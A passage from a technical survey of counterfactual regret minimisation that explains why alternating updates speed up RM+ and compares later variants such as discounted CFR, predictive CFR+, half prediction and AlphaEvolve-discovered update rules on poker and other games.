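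Each player picks 0 or 1. If both pick 1, player 2 pays player 1 one chip, and otherwise nobody pays. Player 2 can always pick 0 and lose nothing, so the value of the game is zero. Suppose both players pick 0 in even rounds and 1 in odd rounds.

In an even round, player 2 is picking 0, so player 1 earns nothing with either action and has no regret. Player 1 then switches to 1. Against that 1, picking 0 costs player 2 nothing and picking 1 would have cost a chip, so player 2 has no regret either. In an odd round, both players are picking 1. Player 1 earns a chip, the most possible, and then switches to 0. Against that 0, both of player 2's actions cost nothing. After any even number of rounds, both players have exactly zero regret.

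Yet on average each player picks 1 half the time. Player 1 could earn half a chip against player 2's average strategy by always picking 1, while player 2 could hold player 1's average strategy to zero. The gap stays at 0.5 however long the players continue. Exploitability here is half the gap, so the 0.5 that Burch and colleagues report becomes 0.25.

Farina and colleagues regarded the problem as more theoretical than practical. Programmers had used alternating updates for years, and nothing like the counterexample seemed to happen with CFR+. But Farina's group suspected that the problem might explain some erratic behaviour they had noticed when using alternating updates with other regret minimisers.

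### The missing term

Burch and colleagues published the repair in 2019. Let *x̄* now be the average of player 1's strategies after each update, *x*₂ to *x*_T₊₁, and *ȳ* the average of *y*₁ to *y*_T. The regrets that the players actually accumulate are

*R*₁ = *T* max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *ȳ*) − Σₜ *u*(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ)

*R*₂ = Σₜ *u*(*x*ₜ₊₁, *y*ₜ) − *T* min over *y* of *u*(*x̄*, *y*)

Adding them and rearranging gives

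gap(*x̄*, *ȳ*) = (*R*₁ + *R*₂) / *T* − (1/*T*) Σₜ [*u*(*x*ₜ₊₁, *y*ₜ) − *u*(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ)]

Each bracket is what player 1 gains by updating, measured against the strategy player 2 is still using. The gap therefore equals the sum of the two average regrets minus player 1's average improvement. In the counterexample, player 1 loses a chip in every odd round by dropping the winning action, and the switch in even rounds changes nothing. The average improvement is therefore −0.5, which accounts for the whole gap.

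In the matching pennies run, the regrets after seven rounds are 2.76 and 3.81, which together average 0.94 per round. The row player's gains add up to 4.156, or 0.59 per round. Subtracting the average gain from the average regret leaves the gap of 0.35.

### Why an update never hurts the player who makes it

The repair is complete if player 1's improvement is never negative. Burch and colleagues proved this for both regret matching and RM+ by changing the stored values one action at a time. Li and Huang give a shorter proof for RM+.

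Let *r*(*a*) be player 1's regret for action *a* in the current round, *Q*(*a*) the stored value before the update and *Q*′(*a*) the value after it. Since the new probabilities add up to 1, the improvement equals the new strategy's average of the regrets, Σₐ *x*ₜ₊₁(*a*) *r*(*a*). The new probabilities are the new stored values divided by their sum *S*′, so

improvement = Σₐ *Q*′(*a*) *r*(*a*) / *S*′ = Σₐ (*Q*′(*a*) − *Q*(*a*)) *r*(*a*) / *S*′

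The second step holds because the old stored values, multiplied by the regrets, sum to zero. RM+ raises a stored value only when the regret is positive and lowers it only when the regret is negative, so no term in the last sum is below zero. If every new stored value is zero, the player mixes the actions equally both before and after the update, and the improvement is zero. In round 2 of the table, the row player's stored values go from (0, 0.75) to (3, 0.75) and the regrets are 3 and 0. The formula gives 3 × 3 / 3.75 = 2.4, which matches the table.

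The same argument covers regret matching, with the positive parts of the cumulative regrets in place of the stored values. A positive part also never falls when the instantaneous regret is positive and never rises when it is negative.

Extending the single-decision result to a whole game takes one more step, because a player who updates changes strategy at every information set at once, while the regrets at an early decision were computed using the player's old strategy at later ones. Burch and colleagues work backwards from the end of the tree. At a player's last decision, the value of an action does not depend on the player's own strategy, so the single-decision result applies directly. One decision earlier, the new strategy does at least as well as the old one if the later values are held fixed. Those values have in fact stayed the same or risen, so the new strategy still does at least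 as well when they are updated. Repeating this argument back to the start of the game shows that the update never lowers the player's average payoff.

With equal weights, CFR with either rule therefore has a gap no larger than its average regrets, as under simultaneous updates. The same algebra applies to the linear averages of CFR+ if we weight round *t* by *t*. The improvement terms stay non-negative and the lemma about weighted sums still limits the regrets, so the 2015 bound holds unchanged.

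The repair depends on a property of two particular rules, so it does not cover every regret minimiser, and a guarantee for simultaneous updates does not automatically extend to alternating ones. Nguyen and colleagues observe that papers on CFR variants often run experiments with alternating updates while their proofs cover simultaneous ones. Predictive RM+, which adds a guess about the next regret, still has no general convergence guarantee under alternating updates.

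### The size of the speed-up

The improvement term lowers the gap, which Burch and colleagues saw as some theoretical reason for the speed of alternating updates, but it cannot be the whole reason. In October 2026, Li and Huang measured both parts of the formula on 47 small matrix games, using RM+ and linear averages for 20,000 iterations. The median final gap was 41 times as large with simultaneous updates as with alternating updates. On a logarithmic scale, lower regrets accounted for 60% of this difference in the median game, and the improvement term for the rest.

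The square root of the sum of all player 1's squared regrets so far bounds player 1's total regret. It also gives a lower bound on the improvement term. Over any stretch of rounds in which RM+ resets nothing, the total improvement is at least the growth of this square root divided by √*m*, where *m* is player 1's number of actions. This still doesn't prove a faster rate, because it doesn't explain why the regrets themselves are smaller.

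A common explanation is that alternation works like prediction. Optimistic regret minimisers predict the next regret and choose a strategy as if they had already observed it. Under alternation, player 2 sees player 1's next strategy before choosing, which looks like optimism with a perfect prediction.

### Testing the prediction account

Li and Huang built a predictive version of RM+ that gives player 2 the same information as alternation does. In both methods, player 1 updates as usual, and player 2 then calculates regrets against player 1's new strategy. These are the fresh regrets, and the regrets against player 1's previous strategy are the old regrets.

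- With alternating updates, player 2 adds the fresh regrets to the stored values, as RM+ normally does.
- With one-sided prediction, player 2 adds only the old regrets to the stored values. The fresh regrets count when player 2 chooses the next strategy, and player 2 then discards them.

If the prediction account were right, the predictive and alternating versions should behave much alike. Li and Huang first compared them on two-action games in which player 1 wins *a* if both players choose the first action, wins 1 if both choose the second, and loses 1 otherwise. Across 60 values of *a* between 1.05 and 4, the predictive version's final gap was between 5 and 154 times as large as the alternating version's, with a median of 28.7 times.

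They then tested the methods on the 47 matrix games and three games with trees: Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and liar's dice, a bidding game with concealed dice. The table gives each method's error as a multiple of the error under alternating updates, after 20,000 iterations for the matrix games and 10,000 for the others. A figure below 1 means the method did better than alternation.

| Method | Matrix games (median) | Kuhn poker | Leduc hold'em | Liar's dice |
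|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous updates | 41 | 119 | 321 | 8.0 |
| One-sided prediction | 33 | 75 | 1,540 | 1.9 |
| Alternating, 20% of the old strategy mixed in | 20 | 40 | 88 | 1.6 |
| Simultaneous, both players predict | 0.13 | 0.07 | 32 | 3.8 |

Li and Huang decided in advance that a method would count as reproducing alternation only if its median gap on the matrix games was within a factor of three. None of the four methods met this criterion, though one-sided prediction came within that factor on 8 of the 47 games.

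### Keeping the fresh signal

The proposed mechanism concerns what happens to the fresh regrets after player 2 has used them. Suppose player 2 has been choosing the first action with probability 0.625, and the fresh regrets are −0.015 for the first action and 0.025 for the second. Adding them to stored values of 25 and 15 changes the probability of the first action only slightly, to 24.985/40.01, or 0.624. If the stored values are 0.005 and 0.003, the same small regrets make the first total negative and the second positive, so player 2 switches entirely to the second action.

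One-sided prediction tends to produce such tiny values. When player 2 always plays the better action, that action has no regret, because there is nothing to gain by switching to it. The other action has negative regret, so its stored value shrinks while the first does not grow. In the two-action family, the stored values never exceeded 0.0085 in the second half of the runs. Player 2 played a single action with certainty in 33% to 95% of those rounds, switching abruptly between the two.

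Under alternation the fresh regrets accumulate, and player 2's stored values added up to between 37 and 60. As regrets build up, a new regret of a given size moves the strategy less, and the players circle the equilibrium in shrinking steps. One-sided prediction mainly hurts player 1, whose opponent's strategy keeps jumping. In the median matrix game, player 1's regret was 23 times as large with one-sided prediction as under alternation.

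Two further tests support this explanation. The first permanently kept a fraction of the fresh regrets and discarded the rest, without changing their total influence on the next strategy. The median gap was 32 times that of full alternation when player 2 kept a quarter and 1.7 times when player 2 kept half. The difference disappeared at three quarters. In the two poker games, keeping half still left the error more than four times as large as with full alternation.

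The second test multiplied all payoffs by a factor that differed from 1 by only 10⁻¹³. Scaling the payoffs does not affect the strategies RM+ produces, so only rounding errors could change them. The alternating runs barely changed, but the predictive runs eventually followed visibly different paths in 33 of the 47 games, as one would expect if tiny differences can switch player 2 from one action to another.

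The comparison applies to RM+, not to alternation in general. The ranking reverses for *fictitious play*, in which each player plays the action with the highest regret. *Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization* (2026) cites a proof that adding prediction keeps fictitious play's total regret constant in two-action games with a single equilibrium that mixes both actions. With alternation instead of prediction, its regret can grow like √*T* even in matching pennies.

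### What is proved

A theorem that holds for any matrix game describes part of the mechanism. When an update adds the fresh regrets to the stored values, the strategy changes by at most twice the size of those regrets divided by the sum of the old stored values. With one-sided prediction, the next strategy depends almost entirely on the fresh regrets if the stored values are small compared with them.

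The claim about whole runs is weaker. It applies only to the two-action family, and assumes that under alternation player 2's probability for each action eventually stays above some fixed level η, while player 1 keeps mixing both actions. Then either one-sided prediction returns to playing a single action infinitely often, and the two versions' strategies differ by at least 2η in total each time, or it eventually stops doing so.

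Li and Huang could not prove the assumption or rule out the second possibility. In runs of 200,000 iterations, the assumption held for all 60 values of *a* and one-sided prediction kept returning to single actions. Both findings held when the calculations were repeated at four levels of numerical precision. Even a full proof would concern only the distance between strategies. No theorem implies the measured 5-to-154-fold difference in the gap.

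They had hoped to show that the two versions always stay a fixed distance apart. Their data ruled this out, because the alternating version's circling strategy sometimes passes close to the other version's position.

### The explanations left standing

The study tested three other explanations. One is that alternation works by damping the players' swings. If so, mixing some of the old strategy into each new one should do little harm, but mixing in just 0.1% raised the median gap by a factor of 1.7.

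Another account treats alternation as an ordinary simultaneous update with slightly newer information. Li and Huang tested this by computing player 2's regrets from a mix of player 1's old and new strategies. With 1% of the weight on the old strategy, the median gap was 2.6 times as large as with alternation. With all the weight on the old strategy, which is the simultaneous method, it was 41 times as large, and with strategies from 16 rounds earlier it was 1,408 times as large. They count this as evidence against the account, but the gap does grow steadily as the information gets older. The result rules out the idea that a small delay has only a small effect, and fresh information remains the most important ingredient they found.

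Prediction by both players, the third account of the speed-up, is not the same effect as alternation. It beat alternation on most of the matrix games and in Kuhn poker but did much worse in Leduc hold'em. Using both techniques gave a median gap about three times smaller than the better of the two alone.

The results on liar's dice limit how far these conclusions reach. Li and Huang had expected one-sided prediction to fall as far behind alternation there as in Leduc hold'em, but it did not. On two larger versions of the game, with about 51,000 and 295,000 states, its error was 0.98 and 1.09 times that of alternation. The strategies still differed, but prediction solved those games about as well. Alternation's lead over simultaneous updates also shrank, from a factor of 8 on the smallest version to 5.1 and 3.1 on the two larger ones. All of these games are tiny compared with limit hold'em,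 so they are weak evidence of how large either effect would be there.

Most of the tests are therefore compatible with an explanation based on stored fresh regrets, but no theorem connects that explanation to speed. Li and Huang also leave open explanations they did not test, such as a player keeping its predictions from round to round. For Hedge, *Alternating Regret for Online Convex Optimization* (2025) reports a proof that alternating updates make the gap shrink in proportion to 1/*T*^(2/3), faster than the usual 1/√*T*. It is still unknown whether alternation improves the rate for plain RM+.

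## Discounting and prediction: the variants that followed CFR+

RM+ resets negative regrets, which otherwise keep a player from returning to an action that has become good, but it doesn't reduce large positive ones. An action that looked excellent in an early iteration keeps its large regret until later regrets reduce it, and Brown and Sandholm showed that this can take hundreds of thousands of iterations. They addressed this by shrinking old regrets as the run goes on. In 2021 Farina, Kroer and Sandholm proposed predicting the next regret and acting on the prediction, in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability*. Most later variants of CFR use one or both ideas.

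### One disastrous action

Suppose a player repeatedly chooses among three actions that always pay 0, 1 and −1,000,000. All three start with equal probability, so the first round earns about −333,333 on average. The first action then has a regret of 333,333 and the second a regret of 333,334. In the next round the player therefore chooses these two actions with almost equal probability, although the second pays more. According to Brown and Sandholm, CFR+ needs 471,407 iterations before it always chooses the second action.

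The sum-of-squares argument from the regret matching proof explains this number. Each round raises the second action's regret by exactly 1 relative to the first's, so after *t* rounds the two differ by *t*. The sum of their squares starts above 200 billion and grows by at most 1 per round, so it hardly changes. When the first regret reaches zero and the player abandons that action, the second must therefore be about √2 × 333,333, or 471,405. This is also the difference between the two regrets, so about 471,405 rounds have passed.

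Linear CFR weights iteration *t* by *t* in both the regrets and the average strategy. The difference after *t* iterations is 1 + 2 + … + *t*, which reaches 471,405 after about 970 iterations. Brown and Sandholm also report 970 iterations.

Real games contain many such actions, for example calling a huge bet with a hopeless hand. CFR starts by playing every action equally often, so it plays them often in its first iterations.

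### Three decay factors

Linear CFR shrinks everything at the same rate. Discounted CFR, or DCFR, has a separate rate for each of three quantities. In iteration *t* the program multiplies

- each positive cumulative regret by *t*^α / (*t*^α + 1),
- each negative cumulative regret by *t*^β / (*t*^β + 1),
- the running total for the average strategy by (*t* / (*t* + 1))^γ.

Setting all three parameters to 1 gives linear CFR. With α = ∞ and β = −∞, positive regrets keep their full value and negative ones are reset to zero, as in CFR+. Brown and Sandholm found that the best setting varied from game to game, but that α = 3/2, β = 0 and γ = 2 did consistently well, and they recommend it as the default.

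With β = 0, the program halves every negative regret in each iteration. If an action can lose at most Δ per round relative to the current strategy, its regret never falls below −2Δ, whereas plain CFR has no such floor. The action can therefore recover within a few rounds once it becomes good.

Setting α = 3/2 discounts strongly at first and hardly at all after that. The first three factors are 0.50, 0.74 and 0.84, and by iteration 100 the factor is 0.999. The product of all the factors is about 0.11, so positive regrets from the first iteration keep about 11% of their value however long the run lasts. In the three-action example, the same calculation as before gives roughly 52,000 rounds, which is nine times faster than CFR+ but far slower than linear CFR.

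Brown and Sandholm settled on mild discounting after a stronger version, which combined linear weights on the regrets with the zero floor of CFR+, did worse than both linear CFR and CFR+ in the games they tested. The stronger version's worst-case bound was no worse than linear CFR's, so the bound did not predict this result. DCFR's bound is also only a constant factor above CFR's.

Programs for large games save time by skipping the branches that follow actions with very negative regrets. This works best if those regrets can keep falling, but with β = 0 they settle at a constant. Setting β = 1/2 lets them fall without limit, though more slowly than in plain CFR.

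### Results on no-limit poker

Brown and Sandholm tested these variants on four subgames of heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a player may bet any amount up to the $20,000 they start with. The subgames came from Libratus, a program that defeated top professionals. Two began at the third of the four betting rounds, with pots of $500 and $4,780, and two at the last, with pots of $500 and $3,750. The fifth test was Goofspiel, a bidding game. Each player starts with five cards and secretly bids one per round, and the higher bid wins a prize card.

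DCFR with the recommended setting did at least as well as CFR+ in every game tested. Its exploitability was usually two or three times lower in the poker subgames and practically identical in Goofspiel. The setup slightly favoured CFR+, which used *t*² weights in the average strategy instead of its usual linear ones.

Linear CFR did much better than CFR+ in the two subgames with a $500 pot, but it fell behind over long runs. When the pot is small and the players can still bet thousands, a wrong decision can cost many times the pot, as in the three-action example. Linear CFR did poorly in Goofspiel, which has few such mistakes. Users of these programs usually stop after 100 to 1,000 iterations, so a strong start can matter more than the long-run rate of convergence.

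The other settings of β mattered less. Erasing negative regrets instead of halving them usually worked equally well, but it occasionally caused a jump in exploitability that took many iterations to undo. Setting β = 1/2 matched the default in poker but did noticeably worse in Goofspiel.

Four of the five test games were parts of the same poker game, which is a narrow basis for a general ranking. When Farina, Kroer and Sandholm later ran DCFR on a wider set of games, it did no better than CFR+ on most games other than poker, and often did worse.

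### Regret matching as online optimisation

Predictive CFR+ came out of a discovery about regret matching. In Blackwell's geometric argument, the player chooses actions in proportion to the components of a vector θ, which makes the round's new regret vector perpendicular to θ. Blackwell's method takes θ from the current average regrets, but any sensible rule for choosing a θ with no negative components would also work.

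Farina, Kroer and Sandholm chose the direction with two standard methods from optimisation, both of which have a step size η. Follow-the-regularised-leader looks for the direction that fits the whole history best, minus a penalty for its length. It picks the θ ≥ 0 that maximises

Σₐ *R*ₜ(*a*) θ(*a*) − (1/2η) Σₐ θ(*a*)²

Online mirror descent considers only the latest round, and its penalty is for moving away from the current direction:

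Σₐ *r*ₜ(*a*) θ(*a*) − (1/2η) Σₐ (θ(*a*) − θₜ(*a*))²

Both problems can be solved one action at a time. The first gives θₜ₊₁(*a*) = η max(*R*ₜ(*a*), 0), which is η times the positive cumulative regret. The second gives θₜ₊₁(*a*) = max(θₜ(*a*) + η *r*ₜ(*a*), 0), which is η times the value that RM+ stores. The player's probabilities are proportional to θ, so the step size η cancels. Follow-the-regularised-leader therefore produces the same strategies as regret matching, and online mirror descent produces the same strategies as RM+.

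This was surprising because Tammelin had introduced RM+ as a practical fix, with no optimisation theory behind it. The ranking of the two methods also changes. Follow-the-regularised-leader tends to do better when applied directly to the players' strategies, but RM+ is much faster than regret matching.

In a game tree, the step size cancels separately at each information set. Chakrabarti and colleagues think this partly explains why CFR+ and its predictive version are fast, since the size of the regrets varies so much across the tree. When they compared average strategies, predictive CFR+ beat a method they had designed whose step size cancels only for the strategy as a whole. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the result supports this explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of the step size.

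### The prediction step

Both optimisation methods have predictive versions, which receive a guess about the next round before they choose. Applying the predictive version of mirror descent gives predictive RM+. It updates its stored values *Q*ₜ(*a*) exactly as RM+ does, but adds a predicted regret *m*ₜ₊₁(*a*) when it chooses the next strategy:

σₜ₊₁(*a*) = max(*Q*ₜ(*a*) + *m*ₜ₊₁(*a*), 0) / Σ_b max(*Q*ₜ(*b*) + *m*ₜ₊₁(*b*), 0)

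The usual prediction is that the next round's regret will equal the last one's, so *m*ₜ₊₁ = *r*ₜ. The latest regret then counts twice in the next strategy, but only regrets that actually occurred enter the stored values. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, implement this by saving the regrets, adding the prediction as if it were a real observation, computing the strategy and then restoring the saved regrets.

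In the simultaneous run of skewed matching pennies with RM+, the column player finished round 3 with stored values of 0.75 for heads and 1.2 for tails. The regrets in that round were 0 and 1.2. RM+ showed tails with probability 0.62 in round 4. Predictive RM+ would add the round 3 regrets to the stored values, giving 0.75 and 2.4, and show tails with probability 0.76. It would use these sums only to choose the round 4 strategy, so the stored values would remain 0.75 and 1.2.

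The regret of predictive RM+ is at most

√2 × √(Σₜ Σₐ (*r*ₜ(*a*) − *m*ₜ(*a*))²)

so it depends on the prediction errors, not on the size of the regrets. If every prediction were perfect, the bound would be zero. With poor predictions it still grows no faster than √*T*.

Brown and Sandholm had already tried counting the latest regret twice in their own variants. This helped linear CFR in the two small-pot subgames, hurt it in the other two, and made DCFR worse in all four.

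### Where prediction beat CFR+

Predictive CFR+ runs predictive RM+ at every information set, updates the players alternately and weights iteration *t* by *t*² in the average strategy. An iteration takes almost the same amount of computation as in CFR+. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm compared it with CFR+, linear CFR and DCFR on 18 games.

Predictive CFR+ gained the most in Battleship, where players hide ships on a grid and take turns firing at each other's squares, and in a pursuit-evasion game, where one side tries to intercept the other. Its error was between a thousand and a million times smaller than the other methods' after 500 iterations, and around ten billion times smaller after 2,000. In Goofspiel it was three to ten times better. It was also the fastest method on Kuhn poker and far ahead on a two-by-two matrix game where CFR+ converges slowly. Liar's dice was the only game outside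 poker where it had no clear lead, finishing about level with DCFR.

The order reversed on the larger poker games, where DCFR was the fastest. Predictive CFR+ was only slightly faster than CFR+ on Leduc hold'em, and the two were nearly the same on a last-round no-limit subgame from Libratus. When both weighted the average by *t*², CFR+ was slightly faster than its predictive version on these two games, although the same weights slowed CFR+ in every game except poker and liar's dice.

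Prediction accuracy followed the same pattern. Predictions in Battleship and pursuit-evasion became extremely precise early in the run. The average error was around 10⁻⁵ in Goofspiel and 10⁻³ in the no-limit subgame. The errors depend on the size of each game's payoffs, so comparing them across games is only suggestive, but they are consistent with the regret bound. They don't explain why poker regrets are harder to predict from one iteration to the next.

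### Combining the two ideas

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm ended by asking whether anyone could build a predictive version of DCFR. In 2024, Xu and colleagues built one, predictive discounted CFR+, which shrinks the stored regrets, resets negative ones to zero and adds a prediction. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Xu's group used α = 2.3 for this method and α = 1.5 for discounted CFR+, the same method without the prediction. A larger α means weaker discounting, so regrets from the first iteration permanently keep about a third of their value with α = 2.3, compared with 11% with α = 1.5.

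Another line of work weakens the prediction. Meng and colleagues (2026) gave the accumulation of regrets and the prediction different step sizes, which they called asymmetric. When the ratio of the two is fixed, this amounts to multiplying the predicted regret by a constant λ:

σₜ₊₁(*a*) is proportional to max(*Q*ₜ(*a*) + λ *r*ₜ(*a*), 0)

RM+ has λ = 0 and predictive RM+ has λ = 1. The simple version of Meng's method uses λ = 1/3. Nguyen and colleagues proposed λ = 1/2, which they call half prediction, because it lets them prove convergence under alternating updates.

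| Variant | Discount exponent α | Weight of the prediction λ |
|---|---|---|
| CFR+ | none | 0 |
| Discounted CFR+ | 1.5 | 0 |
| Predictive CFR+ | none | 1 |
| Half-prediction CFR+ | none | 1/2 |
| Simple asymmetric predictive CFR+ | none | 1/3 |
| Predictive discounted CFR+ | 2.3 | 1 |

The third development replaces fixed parameters with schedules that change during the run. Naifeng Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm (2026) applied such schedules to both the discounting and the average. In one schedule, iteration *k* multiplies the weights of all earlier strategies by ((*k* − 1)/*k*) raised to the power 30 − 5*k*/*T*, where *T* is the planned length of the run. The exponent falls from 30 to 25, whereas weights of *t*² correspond to a constant exponent of 2. By the end of the run, the strategy from the halfway point counts about a hundred-millionth as much as the last one, compared with a quarter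 as much under *t*² weights.

Such an average is close to the current strategy but smooths out its latest fluctuations. Nguyen and colleagues found that it tracked the current strategy closely on most of their games, usually with lower exploitability, and that both were far better than a plain average. Unlike fixed weights, this method requires the user to choose *T* in advance.

### Update rules found by AlphaEvolve

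People designed all of these variants by hand. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, gave the task to AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary system for improving programs. It keeps a population of programs, has a language model rewrite one of them, scores the result and adds it to the population. The search started from CFR+, and the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could rewrite three functions: how regrets accumulate, how the next strategy follows from them, and how the average strategy is weighted. The score was the exploitability after 1,000 iterations.

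AlphaEvolve trained on four games: three-player Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, Goofspiel with four cards and liar's dice with five-sided dice. Li and colleagues tested the result on fourteen other games, including larger versions of these four and variants of Blotto and Battleship. Some of the games have three or four players, where no theorem guarantees that low regret leads to an equilibrium.

The search produced volatility-adaptive discounted CFR, a complicated method that adjusts its discounting to how much recent regrets fluctuate. Compared with seven baselines, including DCFR, predictive CFR+ and predictive discounted CFR+, it had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games and was among the best three on the rest.

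Li and colleagues then removed its components one at a time to see which mattered. They averaged the results on a logarithmic scale over the middle half of the games. The table converts their scores into the factors by which exploitability rose, so a figure below 1 means that the simpler method did better.

| Change to the evolved method | Training games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| No delay before averaging | 180,000 | 100 |
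| No separate discounting of positive and negative regrets | 16,000 | 12 |
| No prediction | 11 million | 8 |
| No boost to new regrets | 9 | 1.6 |
| No tracking of fluctuations | 7 | 1.1 |
| Only the first three components kept | 6 | 0.76 |

The middle half of four training games is only two games, so the first column says little about typical performance. It does show how closely the search had fitted the method to its training games. On new games, the simplified method in the last row was better than the original. Li and colleagues call it warm-started optimistic predictive CFR, and its regret update is close to that of DCFR:

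*R*ₜ(*a*) = *d* × *R*ₜ₋₁(*a*) + *r*ₜ(*a*)

The factor *d* uses the exponent 1.5 if the old regret is positive and −0.1 if it is negative. Negative regrets therefore lose half their value at the start and about two-thirds per iteration by the end. The next strategy is proportional to

max(0, *d* × *R*ₜ(*a*) + *r*ₜ(*a*) / (1 + *t*/100))^1.5

where *d* now depends on the sign of *R*ₜ(*a*). The prediction has nearly its full weight at first, half at iteration 100 and one-eleventh at iteration 1,000. The search thus arrived, like Meng's group and Nguyen's, at less than full prediction. Raising the result to the power 1.5 favours the actions with the most regret. The average strategy ignores the first 500 iterations and then uses weights of *t*².

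That delay was the most valuable component on new games, but it is an extended form of the averaging delay that Tammelin proposed in 2014. Its length suits runs of 1,000 iterations, the only length that Li and colleagues scored. Someone who stopped after 400 iterations would have no average strategy. They also list as limits the single run of the search, the three families of games that appear in both training and testing, and the lack of a proof that the method converges. All their games have fewer than 350,000 information sets.

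### Six variants on fifteen games

In November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues compared six methods, all with alternating updates, on 15 games ranging from Kuhn poker, with 58 game states, to a no-limit hold'em subgame with about 35 billion. Five of the methods were the variants in the earlier table, excluding CFR+. The sixth, increasing-regret predictive CFR+, adjusts the regrets so that their overall size never falls, but this takes extra computation in each iteration.

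The test counted how many iterations each method needed to bring exploitability down to 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. Each checkpoint used the better of two strategies, the current one and the average with the falling exponent described above. All the methods used the same averaging rules, so the two discounted methods did not use the averaging weights their designers had chosen.

The table gives the number of iterations needed with full prediction divided by the number needed with half prediction, so figures above 1 favour half prediction. A dash means that neither method reached the target. At least one method reached it in 33 of the 45 combinations of game and target. Half prediction needed fewer iterations in 20 of these and full prediction in 6. The other 7 were draws, with a ratio that rounded to 1.0.

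| Game | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit-evasion | 3.2 | 66 | more than 312 |
| Liar's dice, 5 sides | 2.5 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Liar's dice, 8 sides | 1.8 | – | – |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Leduc hold'em, standard deck | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Leduc hold'em, 9 ranks | 1.0 | 0.52 | – |
| Leduc hold'em, 13 ranks | 1.1 | 1.6 | – |
| Battleship | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
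| Three no-limit hold'em subgames | 1.2 to 1.4 | – | – |

The clearest exception was Battleship, where full prediction reached every target in roughly half the iterations or fewer. It also reached 10⁻⁶ about twice as fast on Leduc hold'em with nine ranks, although half prediction did better with thirteen. The number of ranks therefore doesn't predict which multiplier works better. At the other extreme, full prediction had not reached 10⁻⁹ on the pursuit-evasion game after 50,000 iterations.

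Nguyen and colleagues also ranked all six methods on the 33 combinations in which at least three reached the target, counting a tie for first as a first place.

| Method | First in iterations | Top three in iterations | First in running time | Top three in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half prediction | 10 | 28 | 14 | 30 |
| One-third prediction | 10 | 22 | 10 | 24 |
| Full prediction | 3 | 19 | 5 | 21 |
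| Predictive discounted | 6 | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| Increasing-regret predictive | 2 | 17 | 0 | 9 |
| Discounted, no prediction | 6 | 8 | 5 | 8 |

Discounted CFR+ was the fastest on the no-limit subgames but had the fewest top-three finishes overall. Half prediction was the most consistent, though it tied with one-third prediction on first-place finishes by iteration count. The running times come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little. The group that proposed half prediction also designed the comparison, and the comparison's rules may suit some methods better than others. Repeating it with each method's own averaging weights would show how much the rules affect the results.

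### Which variant for which game

For large poker games, the evidence favours discounting without prediction. Three overlapping groups from Carnegie Mellon University tested variants on no-limit subgames in 2018, 2021 and 2026, and DCFR or its zero-floor version performed best each time. This is probably because the stakes are high relative to the pot, which causes large early mistakes that discounting removes. Linear CFR is worth considering for such games when only a few hundred iterations are feasible.

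For games outside poker, prediction is usually better than discounting, and it needs no discount exponents. Reducing the prediction's weight to a half or a third improves the results on liar's dice, Goofspiel and pursuit-evasion. Full prediction is also worth trying because of its results on Battleship. For an unfamiliar game, a weight of a half is the safest first choice, because it was among the three fastest in 28 of the 33 rankings.

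The evolved method may do even better in short runs on small games, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test it, and Li and colleagues did not test half prediction. The two studies also measured different things, since one fixed the number of iterations and the other the target.

CFR+ never ranked first alone on any game that Brown and Sandholm or Farina, Kroer and Sandholm described, though it tied with DCFR for first on Goofspiel. A programmer can turn CFR+ into DCFR by changing how the regrets and the average strategy decay, or switch to half prediction by adding half of the latest regret when choosing the next strategy.

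## Proven convergence rates and the behaviour of the current strategy

The choice between CFR variants depends on measurements, because their proven convergence rates hardly differ. For both CFR and CFR+, the proven bound on the error shrinks only like 1/√*T*. In practice CFR+ often converges much faster, as in Burch's runs on Leduc hold'em and Rhode Island hold'em, where its error fell at about 1/*T*^1.5. Zhang and colleagues note that the fastest practical solvers, all based on regret matching, reach 1/*T* or better.

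The guarantee is not simply pessimistic, however. Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2023), in *Regret Matching+*, found a game with three actions per player in which the slow rate seems to be the true one. The entries are the row player's winnings:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At the only equilibrium, the row player uses the probabilities 1/12, 1/12 and 5/6, the column player uses 1/3, 5/12 and 1/4, and every action gives the row player an expected payoff of 1/4. RM+ with alternating updates and predictive RM+ both slowed down on this game after about 10,000 iterations. Over the last million iterations, the gap of the linearly weighted averages fell as 1/*T*^0.497 for RM+ and 1/*T*^0.496 for predictive RM+. Before this, the slowest reported rate for RM+ was 1/*T*^0.74, and nobody knew of a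 hard game for predictive RM+.

### Small stored values, large swings

Under RM+, new regrets that barely change the strategy when the stored values are large can overturn it when those values are close to zero. Farina and colleagues constructed a sequence of payoffs that keeps a player's strategy swinging permanently. The player has two actions, and the second always pays 0.

| Round | Chance of the first action | Payoff of the first action | Stored values afterwards |
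|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −2 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | −2 | 0, 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2, 2 |
| 5 | 1/2 | −4 | 0, 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 4, 4 |

The pattern continues with payoffs that double every two rounds. For a run of fixed length, dividing all the payoffs by the largest absolute value brings them between −1 and 1 without changing the strategies. The player therefore jumps between (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1) in every round, however long the run. Another payoff sequence has the same effect on predictive RM+.

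This does not harm the player, because the stored values are never below the player's true regrets, so small stored values mean little regret. The opponent does worse, because they must learn against a strategy that keeps jumping. When both players used predictive RM+ on the 3×3 game, the row player's strategy changed sharply in a repeating pattern, while the column player's hardly moved. The row player's regret stayed near zero, but the column player's grew almost like √*T* and so set the rate at which the gap shrank.

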